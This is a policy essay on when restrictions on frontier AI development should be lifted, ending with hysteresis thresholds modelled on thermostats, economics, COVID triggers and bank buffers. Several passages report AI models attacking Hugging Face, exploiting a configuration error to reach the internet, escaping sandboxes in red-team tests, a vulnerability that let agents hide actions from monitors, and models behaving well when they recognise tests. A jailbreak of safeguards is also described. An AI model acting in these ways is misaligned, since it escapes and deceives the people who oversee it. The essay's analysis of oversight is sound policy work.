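A condition on safeguards addresses the danger more directly. Pachocki's example of his milestone is the development of a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Taken literally, the example would be easy to satisfy, because any company could build a new monitor and call it a successor, even if it worked badly.

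A better milestone would specify how well the monitor has to work. A regulator could plant examples of misbehaviour among ordinary AI sessions and count how many the monitor caught. If it caught all *n* of them, the regulator could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3/*n* of such cases. To show a miss rate below one in a thousand, the regulator would have to plant about 3,000 cases and the monitor would have to catch them all. Even then, if a company's models misbehaved 10,000 times a year, the monitor could be expected to miss up to ten of those incidents.

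This calculation assumes that the planted cases resemble real misbehaviour. A company could make the test easy by planting obvious cases, unless a regulator chose them. A model might also behave well because it recognises the test, which would be harder to prevent. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating them, and expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He also doubts that AI's help with safety research will keep pace with the possible acceleration in training. A company could therefore reach the limit long before anyone reached the milestone.

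Pachocki's phrase "our ability to understand and monitor" could mean that each company needs its own working monitor or that the industry as a whole needs one. If each company needs its own, the first to build one can move ahead while the others wait. If the whole industry needs one, a company could hold everybody back by keeping its monitor secret. Altman and Brockman's version is closer to the first reading, since it calls for a demonstration before progress continues. But a company would find it much easier to demonstrate safeguards to itself than to a sceptical regulator.

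The Statement on Superintelligence relies on scientists to judge the safeguards. A panel vote or a survey of researchers could measure consensus once someone decides which researchers count. That choice could determine the outcome. Researchers at AI companies have the best access to the evidence, but many of them would gain from a favourable verdict. Outside researchers are more independent but see less of the evidence. No single scientist could block a broad consensus, though a determined minority might, depending on what "broad" means.

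The signatories also ask for consensus that development *will be* done safely, which is harder to establish than consensus that it *can be*. Scientists would have to trust the companies and governments involved as well as the methods.

Taken literally, Scher and colleagues' standard of development "without these risks" is one nobody could meet, because no test can show that the probability of catastrophe is zero. The earlier weighing of harm against delay doesn't require zero either, because proceeding is the better choice when the probability of even an enormous harm is small enough. To serve as an exit condition, the standard would need a numerical tolerance, or at least a comparison with other risks that governments accept.

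### Institutions

Safeguards that work in one company do little good if another company or country ignores them. The hardwired pause addresses this with inspections. The proposal considers a case in which the United States and China both want to pause, but only if each can verify that the other has done so. If the inspections stopped working, either country could lose its reason to continue. A single party can therefore end the pause for everyone, whereas in most of the other proposals it can at most keep a restriction going.

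Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, estimates that OpenAI trained its frontier model GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. Hiding that many would be difficult, because businesses leave records when they buy expensive equipment and claim tax deductions for it. Fithian and his co-authors concede that an incomplete census of existing chips could undermine the pause.

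Better training methods would make it gradually easier to hide training. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected included rates of improvement of 1.5-fold and threefold a year. After ten years, training a model like Astra would take about 1,700 chips instead of 100,000 at the lower rate, and only two at the higher rate. The higher rate is unlikely to persist for a decade in which researchers have far fewer chips for experiments, but even 1,700 chips would be much easier to hide. Inspections could therefore stop being reliable before the safeguards are ready.

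The pause would also be slow to reverse. Once the old training chips were gone, a government that wanted to resume would have to wait for factories to produce new ones. This delay would warn other countries and prevent the sudden jump in computing power that can follow the end of a cap, but it would also prolong a pause that had turned out to be unnecessary. The proposal suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared work. Their research could show what new training methods can do before governments decide whether to allow them everywhere.

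MIRI's condition on geopolitical instability is much harder to verify than a count of chips. Relations between nuclear powers are never perfectly stable, and a state that benefited from the halt could prolong it by staying hostile. A narrower condition, such as a working inspection system and an agreed procedure for handling violations, would be easier to verify and harder for one state to manipulate.

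### Consent

Even if developers solved the technical problems, people might reasonably refuse to build something much more intelligent than themselves. Altman raises this possibility in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full. He expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress at first, but thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become. Society cannot settle that question by measuring a model.

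The statement requires strong public buy-in for building superintelligence, and polls can measure opinion. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the Future of Life Institute's polling found that 64% agreed with its position of prohibiting superintelligence and 5% favoured the status quo, so opinion would have to shift a long way. The signatories do not say what share of the public would be enough, how long the support would have to last, or which countries' publics count. Poll answers also depend on how the question is worded, and companies could spend heavily on persuading people.

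A vote in Congress is a more definite test because the rules for counting votes are fixed. However, if the president vetoed a repeal, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto, so 34 of the 100 senators could preserve a ban that most members wanted to end. A large enough majority could also repeal the ban even if the danger had not decreased. Voters and legislators can decide which risks to accept, but they need someone to tell them how large those risks are.

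### Should the condition stay open?

Nobody yet knows what would make superintelligence safe, which is a good reason not to fix every detail in advance. Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity scores. He does not know what will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it. A detailed checklist written today could require companies to pass tests for familiar dangers but miss a new one. For example, a law that required chain-of-thought monitors could make companies keep using them after models had learned to hide their reasoning.

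An open condition avoids this problem but leaves the decision to whoever holds power at the time. A government worried about losing to a rival could declare that scientific consensus was broad enough, while one that enjoyed controlling the industry could deny it, and both could claim to be following the Statement on Superintelligence. Power may also have shifted by then, partly because of the restriction. According to the hardwired pause proposal, existing frontier developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position.

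In *People must remain in control of the future*, the writer Stephen Downes (2026) calls OpenAI's evolving limits a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism does not fit the requirement for safeguards, which would stop a company that could not demonstrate them. It is a reasonable criticism of the limit on how far AI may surpass people, because that limit can rise whenever confidence does, and Altman and Brockman don't say whose confidence counts. They also don't define "human capabilities". If the term includes what people can do with AI assistance, each better model could justify a higher limit for the next. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI does not explain the government's role or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

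An AI law could leave the technical standard open but still name the body that decides, the questions it must address and the evidence it must publish. When WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency, its expert committee had no numerical thresholds, but it had a defined role and a set of questions to answer. Amodei would let a regulator set capability thresholds and extend the waiting period he proposes for new models. The regulator might still judge badly, but people would know whom to hold responsible.

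Pachocki wants developers to agree, before they reach the limit, on what they must achieve. Agreeing early gives them time to prepare, and a company that does not yet know whether it will pass a test has less reason to argue for an easy one. The second advantage shrinks as companies approach the limit, and at OpenAI's recent pace, reaching it could take only months.

The vaguer an exit condition is, the more the outcome depends on what happens if nobody decides whether it has been met. Prolonged disagreement keeps the ban in place under the Statement on Superintelligence, but it could end a pause that the United States and China each observe only while they trust the inspections.

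## How the AI restrictions of 2026 were lifted

In 2026, the US government lifted one restriction on frontier models, and OpenAI lifted two that it had placed on itself. Anthropic will decide in January 2027 whether to end a restriction of its own. The government's restriction only limited who could use two finished models. The companies' pauses were closer to a restriction on automated AI research because they limited training and, in one case, the use of AI inside the company.

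### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to block requests for help with dangerous work such as cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. According to Anthropic's account in Quartz, none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

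Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. It required any foreign national, anywhere in the world, to get US permission to use either model, Ghaffary and Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

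Under the order, Anthropic's American researchers needed no licence to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in building new models. But it is the closest example so far of a government restricting a frontier developer and then having to decide when to lift the restrictions.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If this is right, attackers could already get the same help from other models, and keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did little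 for anyone's safety, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

The government never gave its own account of the danger. On 1 July, Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that officials still had not told the company why they had acted. This can be reconciled with Anthropic's post, which describes a sequence of events rather than an official justification. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the White House was worried about people bypassing the models' guardrails, which fits the Amazon report. It remains unexplained why this flaw called for controls on every foreign national, or why the government singled out Anthropic's models if other models could do the same.

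### What Anthropic did and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that good, CAISI's verdict cannot explain why the controls were needed on 12 June but not on 30 June.

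Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to let officials test the safeguards before a broad release. It would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and share its fixes. It would also supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary safety standard for the industry.

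Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recorded some of this in a letter that Bloomberg saw. Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks associated with the models" and to work with the government on standards for future models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the department kept the right to bring back the licences if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The AZB is a little-known outlet, and Bloomberg did not report such a clause.

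Most of these promises have little to do with the flaw Amazon found. Some of them continued work Anthropic was already doing with the government, but the company was also in a weak position to refuse, because its two newest models were switched off and it had filed for a stock-market listing on 1 June. A government that has not said what would end a restriction can ask for whatever the company is willing to concede.

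### Lifting the controls

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, to users the government trusted. That week the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. According to The AZB, industry observers questioned how officials were deciding whom to trust.

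On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Not all earlier users of Mythos 5 regained access immediately. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for its other American and foreign partners, so officials kept some influence over the model after the legal restriction ended.

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Lutnick's public explanation, which was one sentence on X. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", to align the US government and strengthen American leadership in AI. He did not mention a test, a finding or a remaining risk. The word "approve" suggests a licensing system, but the executive order President Trump had signed on 2 June set up only a voluntary framework for early government access.

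Anthropic's post acknowledges that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, the company is drafting one that would score each technique on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people can get hold of it.

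According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. With an agreed score, the government could have announced in June how severe a jailbreak had to be to justify controls and what the company had to fix. But the companies drafting the standard would also be subject to it, which gives them a reason to make their own flaws look minor.

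### OpenAI's August slowdown

In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed two further restrictions. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

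OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI was therefore changing its general standard while deciding whether a particular run was safe. It later said that it had restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after the post. Without a published threshold, outsiders could not tell whether the smaller runs had gone well enough to justify this.

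Small runs may also fail to predict how large ones will behave. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but warned that new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

The August post is much more exact about when to stop. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An outsider with access to the logs could check whether staff had followed this rule, but could not make a comparable check for "more evidence of alignment".

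Much of the work involving Astra, the upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyber capabilities, had to wait until the company had moved that work to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. A legislature could write the same priority into a restriction, so that the restriction would not delay the research needed to lift it.

### OpenAI's September halt

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company halted work on its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some wire reports, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, date the incident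 to 2 September, which doesn't fit an 11-day pause.

This halt was the closest any of the 2026 restrictions came to restricting automated AI research. Besides pausing training, it stopped OpenAI's staff from using the company's best models in their own work. But it was too short to show how much research slows without them.

OpenAI tied the restart to security testing, repairs, and better systems for monitoring models and shutting them down. To test its security, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded, partly by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. According to The Tribune, the company said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it.

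This modest standard allows routes that are difficult to exploit, and easy routes that the monitors would detect. The difficult routes matter more as models improve, because a route that is difficult for this year's agents may be trivial for next year's. The easy routes are acceptable only if the monitors work and staff can respond in time.

A list of repaired flaws also doesn't show how many are left. OpenAI could have estimated this by having two teams search separately and comparing their results. If one team finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the total is about *ab*/*m*, assuming the searches are independent and all flaws are equally easy to find. With 20 and 15 flaws and 10 in common, the total is about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. If only two were in common, the total would be about 150, with about 117 still undiscovered.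 Agents based on the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. Even so, a regulator could use this estimate as an exit condition more easily than a count of repairs.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If agents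 could still avoid monitoring in this way, it would undermine OpenAI's reassurance about concealed escapes, which depends on that monitoring.

OpenAI resumed training under a new restriction. During training, its models now use stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. The restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company didn't describe those safeguards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) based the restriction on the current state of alignment research, monitoring, and the security of internet infrastructure. OpenAI has little control over the security of internet infrastructure, so it could make its own laboratory much safer and still be unable to meet its condition. It could also decide that the internet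 had become secure enough without anyone being able to dispute it.

The same post requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before release. OpenAI makes these decisions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI has held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

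Anthropic's delay until January 2027 will last at least six weeks. It applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay did not follow a particular security breach, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. Amodei wants time to improve security and alignment, and is also concerned about recursive self-improvement.

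The delay does little to slow automated AI research directly, because Anthropic's existing models can keep writing code and running experiments. If training methods become three to ten times as efficient each year, which is within the range of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, they gain about 14% to 30% in six weeks. The January run could therefore produce a somewhat more capable model than the November run would have on the same chips. The delay reduces the danger only if the safeguards improve enough to outweigh that added capability.

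Amodei says that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. This shows that the company has put a lot of work into security, but not how many vulnerabilities remain or how serious they are. He has not published a standard that outsiders could use to judge whether the progress by January is good enough or the delay should be extended. He considers six weeks a significant sacrifice because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. That makes the delay a more credible sign of concern, but also harder to extend.

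### How the decisions compare

| Restriction | Exit criteria stated in advance | Who judges | Outside verification | Staging | Public reasons for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, 12–30 June | None published | The Commerce Department, in talks with the White House | CAISI, part of the same department, tested the safeguards | Mythos 5 for selected US organisations first | One sentence from Lutnick, and a long post from Anthropic |
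| OpenAI's August slowdown | "More evidence of alignment", with no amount given | OpenAI | Not a condition, though OpenAI planned to involve outside organisations | One workload at a time, with safety work first | General aims, published before the large run restarted |
| OpenAI's September halt, 20 September–1 October | No measurable standard | OpenAI | METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes they were told of | Training resumed without internet access | A detailed post 22 days after the restart |
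| Anthropic's delay, to January 2027 or later | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress | Anthropic | Not a condition | None announced | Not yet due |

The export controls lasted 18 days and OpenAI's September halt lasted 11, whereas in several proposals for pausing frontier AI, the pause is expected to last about ten years. One reason is that both short restrictions followed a specific failure that engineers could repair. Engineers would have nothing similar to repair if a government restricted AI research after finding that it was moving twice as fast as before, so the government should not expect that restriction to end as quickly.

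None of the restrictions had a measurable exit condition, so it is hard to say whether any ended too early or too late. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It may have restarted because its safeguards were good enough, because waiting had become too expensive, or both. A standard published during the pause would have helped outsiders tell which.

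An independent judge would not be enough to solve this problem. The Commerce Department was independent of Anthropic, but it explained its decision less fully than OpenAI explained the September restart. It also imposed the controls, tested the safeguards through its own centre and lifted the controls, so nobody outside the government checked its reasoning. A law could require the responsible agency to publish its reasons whenever it imposes or lifts a restriction, with only sensitive technical details removed.

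The restrictions that ended left lasting obligations. Anthropic owes the government early access to some of its future models. OpenAI trains its most capable models offline and monitors them, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the models use. These arrangements resemble the standing recommendations that WHO considered when it ended the COVID-19 emergency, but they are much less secure. OpenAI can drop its new rules at any time, and Anthropic's promises depend on a letter that the government has not published.

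## Setting the exit threshold apart from the entry threshold

None of the restrictions of 2026 had an exit condition that anyone could measure. Suppose a law did have one, and restricted automated AI research when AI sped up progress by more than a factor of two, then lifted the restriction when the factor dropped below two again. If the true factor stayed at exactly two, measurement errors would put about half the readings above the line and half below it. With one reading a quarter, the restriction would switch on or off every six months on average, and companies would keep stopping and restarting their training runs even though the true factor hadn't changed.

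### The thermostat rule

A thermostat avoids this problem by using two temperatures. It might switch the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C. In between, it leaves the heating as it is, so whether the heating is on at 20°C depends on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. Engineers call this dependence on history *hysteresis*. The Schmitt trigger, an electronic circuit, likewise uses two voltages. Its output goes high when the input rises above an upper threshold and goes low only when the input falls below a lower one, so noise smaller than the gap cannot make the output flicker.

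Measurements of AI progress are noisy enough to cross a fairly wide gap, so a law could also require several low readings in a row. Let *m* be the latest reading, *E* the entry threshold, *X* a lower exit threshold, and *k* the number of readings required. The rule is then:

- If there is no restriction, impose one when *m* > *E*.
- If there is a restriction, lift it when the last *k* readings have all been below *X*.
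- Otherwise, change nothing.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A regulator estimates every quarter how many times faster AI makes research. The errors in these estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The restriction begins above 2.0 and ends below 1.4.

If the true factor is still 2.0, a reading below 1.4 has to be wrong by at least 0.6, or 1.5 standard errors. That happens with probability *q* = 6.7%. Let *W*ₖ be the average number of quarters until the regulator sees *k* low readings in a row. Getting the first *k* − 1 takes *W*ₖ₋₁ quarters on average, and the regulator then needs one more reading. With probability *q* it is low and the restriction ends. Otherwise the count goes back to zero. Therefore

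*W*ₖ = *W*ₖ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − *q*)*W*ₖ

or *W*ₖ = (*W*ₖ₋₁ + 1)/*q*. Since *W*₀ = 0, this gives *W*₁ = 1/*q* and *W*₂ = (1 + *q*)/*q*². A single low reading takes 15 quarters on average, while two in a row take 239 quarters, or almost 60 years. The same formula gives the waits for other true factors:

| True factor | Chance that one reading is below 1.4 | Average wait, *k* = 1 | Average wait, *k* = 2 | Average wait, *k* = 4 |
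|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.7% | 15 quarters | 239 quarters | about 54,000 quarters |
| 1.6 | 30.9% | 3.2 quarters | 14 quarters | 158 quarters |
| 1.2 | 69.1% | 1.4 quarters | 3.5 quarters | 11 quarters |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 1.2 quarters | 2.6 quarters | 6.3 quarters |

A wrongful release can come early even if the average wait for one is 239 quarters. Over five years at a true factor of 2.0, the chance of a wrongful release is 75% if one low reading is enough, 8% if the law requires two in a row, and 0.03% if it requires four.

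Requiring four low readings instead of two is safer, but it delays release by about 7.4 quarters on average when the danger really has fallen and the true factor is 1.2. Suppose the regulator thinks 2.0 and 1.2 are equally likely, and that research is dangerous only at 2.0. Over five years, the stricter rule is worth having if a wrongful release would do more harm than losing roughly 24 years of the benefits of unrestricted research. Someone who fears losing control of AI would readily choose the stricter rule, but someone who expects moderate, repairable harm would not.

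The gap also works less well when the true factor lies between the thresholds, because the restriction would still switch on and off, though less often. If the true factor were 1.6, a reading above 2.0 would trigger the restriction after about six quarters on average, and two low readings in a row would end it about 14 quarters later.

### When readings repeat the same error

A standard error of 0.4 is realistic, since the confidence interval around METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic corresponds to a standard error of about 0.33. But assuming independent errors is much too generous.

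METR based its estimate on about a year of models. If a regulator did the same every quarter, each reading would share three-quarters of its data with the one before, and the correlation between their errors would be about 0.75. At a true factor of 2.0, the chance that a low reading is followed by another would rise from 6.7% to 47%. In a simple model where each reading depends only on the previous one, the average wait for two low readings in a row would fall from 239 quarters to about 57. The regulator could avoid the overlap by using separate years of data, but two readings would then take two years.

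A constant bias is worse because taking more readings doesn't remove it. If the method always reads 0.4 too low, a true factor of 2.0 is measured as 1.6, and the method produces two low readings after about 14 quarters.

This kind of bias appeared in METR's February study of software developers. The mix of developers and tasks in the study left out many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. METR concluded that its estimate of AI's effect was probably too low, and expected the problem to get worse as AI improved. A regulator that repeated the study every quarter would repeat the error, and might lift a restriction because of it.

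Bias can also keep a restriction in place. If the regulator takes its baseline from unusually slow years, as METR may have done, and the normal pace is 25% higher than that baseline, a true factor of 1.2 would be measured as 1.5. The average wait for four low readings would then rise from 11 quarters to 63, or almost 16 years.

Using several measures helps only if they don't share errors. Kwa (2026) inferred from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. If both the merged code and the survey give estimates that are too high, because AI makes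 people write a lot of code and feel productive, averaging them won't correct the error.

### Why costly decisions need a wider gap

Even with perfect measurements, a government might want separate thresholds, because switching is expensive and the future is uncertain. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) analyzes this problem for a firm deciding when to enter and leave a market. The firm pays an unrecoverable cost *I* to enter and another, *L*, to leave. It also pays a cost *C* for each unit it produces. If the interest rate is *r* and the price never changes, the firm should enter if the price is above *C* + *rI* and leave if it is below *C* − *rL*.

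In Dixit's model the price follows a random walk, so nobody can predict whether it will rise or fall next. Because of this uncertainty, the firm enters only at a higher price and leaves only at a lower one. It waits to enter so that it can avoid paying *I* just before the price falls, and it stays through a period of losses so that it can avoid paying *I* again if the price recovers. The gap widens with larger sunk costs, which make a mistake more expensive, and with larger price swings, which make it more valuable to wait and see.

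Suppose *C* is 1, *I* is 4, leaving is free, the interest rate is 2.5% a year, and the price has no trend. Without uncertainty, the firm would enter at 1.10 and leave at 1.00. If the price has a volatility of 10% a year, Dixit's equations give an entry price of 1.47 and an exit price of 0.77. At 20% volatility, these become 1.78 and 0.66.

*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, considers a wider range of price patterns and finds that larger sunk costs still tend to widen the gap, but that the effect of volatility depends on the pattern. More persistent shocks make an established firm more likely to leave, since it has less reason to expect a quick recovery. A regulator can likewise put more trust in a low reading if slowdowns in AI progress tend to last, but should demand a lower reading or a longer series of readings if they are lulls between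 new generations of models.

For a government, the main sunk cost comes from lifting a restriction, because companies may then train models that a later restriction cannot remove, so the exit threshold should be low. Under Dixit's model, a government should also wait to impose a restriction until the case for it is well past break-even, because stopping training runs and hiring inspectors costs money it cannot recover. This advice suits governments poorly, because a firm that waits to enter a market loses only profits, whereas a government that waits to restrict AI lets companies build more models. The gap between the two thresholds should therefore come mainly from a low exit threshold, not a high entry threshold.

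### Triggers for lockdowns

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, simulated restrictions with separate thresholds for imposing and lifting them. Imperial College London published the paper, known as Report 9, in March 2020, and it informed British policy. In the simulation, the government introduces social distancing and closes schools when the weekly number of new COVID-19 patients in intensive care rises above an "on" trigger. It lifts these measures when the number falls below an "off" trigger. People with symptoms isolate and their households quarantine throughout.

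The table shows the results for Great Britain over two years, assuming each infected person initially infects 2.4 others. Hospitals could provide about 5,000 intensive care beds. Without any measures, the model predicted 510,000 deaths.

| "On" trigger, new intensive care cases a week | Deaths, "off" at 25% of "on" | Deaths, "off" at 50% | Deaths, "off" at 75% | Peak beds, "off" at 25% | Time under distancing, "off" at 25% |
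|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 15,000 | 16,000 | 1,800 | 77% |
| 200 | 24,000 | 27,000 | 30,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
| 400 | 39,000 | 46,000 | 51,000 | 4,900 | 71% |

In this model, starting distancing early prevents far more deaths than keeping it in place longer. Raising the "on" trigger from 60 to 400 makes deaths about 4.5 times as high, while raising the "off" trigger from 25% to 75% of the "on" trigger increases them by less than a third. Starting early also adds little to the total time spent distancing, which is in force 78% of the time instead of 71%.

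Ferguson and colleagues write that a lower "off" trigger leads to longer periods of distancing but does not affect the proportion of time spent distancing. Both can be true if there are fewer periods. A government that finds it very burdensome to impose or lift a restriction would prefer fewer, longer periods.

The triggers have to allow for delay. Government action takes two to three weeks to affect hospital cases, so cases keep rising after the "on" trigger. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and a restriction based on a similar assessment would start from figures already out of date.

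These results are simulated. Other researchers can reproduce the tables with the code that Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon published as *CovidSim Report 9*, but doing so does not test the assumptions behind them. Report 9 warns of very large uncertainty about how the virus spreads and how people respond to restrictions. It argues that triggers cope with this uncertainty better than a fixed duration does, because the government can react to what happens instead of having to predict it.

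### A buffer that banks build slowly and release fast

Banking regulators use the opposite timing. The *countercyclical capital buffer* is extra capital that banks must hold when excessive lending is building up risk across the financial system. It ranges from zero to 2.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. The Basel Committee sets international banking standards. Under its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), regulators announce increases up to 12 months in advance, but reductions take effect immediately. The buffer applies across the banking system, and separate rules based on capital categories deal with individual weak banks.

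A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets could have a year to find $2.5 billion for the full buffer. If a crisis came, the regulator could free all of it on the same day. The bank could then absorb losses with that money instead of making the crisis worse by cutting back its lending.

Regulators start from a numerical guide that compares the ratio of private credit to gross domestic product (GDP) with its long-term trend. The guide can mislead them in a recession, when the ratio may rise only because GDP has fallen. The Basel Committee therefore expects regulators to check other evidence, such as asset prices and borrowers' ability to repay, and to explain their decisions. It also says that regulators can reduce the buffer gradually if risks recede slowly, but may have to release it at once in a crisis, because credit growth can be slow to reflect it.

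More countries now keep a buffer even when risks appear normal, according to the Basel Committee (2024). They can then release it if a shock arrives without a build-up of credit. MLex's *Countercyclical capital buffers are useful tool for stability, Basel Committee says* (2024) reports that authorities that kept such a buffer found it helpful in crises that began outside finance, including the COVID-19 shutdown.

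### Which timing suits AI

A restriction on automated AI research should begin quickly and end slowly, the reverse of the bank buffer. Banks build the buffer in good times to use in bad ones, so a crisis is the right time to release it. An AI restriction protects people only while it is in force, so a crisis would be a reason to keep it.

A year's notice would also be dangerous. At the pace METR found at Anthropic, developers could make about as much progress in that year as they used to make in two, and they would have a strong reason to start their largest training runs before the restriction began.

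Fast entry makes false alarms more likely. In the invented example, if a single reading above 2.0 were enough to trigger restrictions, research would be restricted 16% of the time when the true factor was 1.6, and 2.3% of the time when it was 1.2. A government could reduce the disruption from a false alarm by first forbidding companies to start new large training runs, then adding heavier restrictions if a second assessment confirmed the acceleration.

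A slow exit is justified only if lifting the restriction too early would do much more harm than delay would. If the harms were similar, waiting for a long series of confirming readings would waste time. In some emergencies the restriction itself can do harm, for example if it stops researchers from using AI to repair software during a cyberattack. The government could exempt that work immediately and keep the other restrictions in place.

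### What the thresholds should measure

The rule works only if a lower reading means less danger. It fails if the measure is the pace of progress and the restriction is a halt on training, because the halt itself would cause the low readings. Four of them would then be no better evidence of reduced danger than one.

Report 9's lockdown triggers are designed to switch distancing on and off repeatedly. Distancing reduces the number of intensive care patients, the government lifts it, and infections rise again until they set off the "on" trigger. Ferguson and colleagues accept this cycle as a way to keep hospitals within capacity until a vaccine arrives. Renewed distancing can bring infections back down, but a renewed restriction on AI research would not remove the models that companies had trained while it was lifted.

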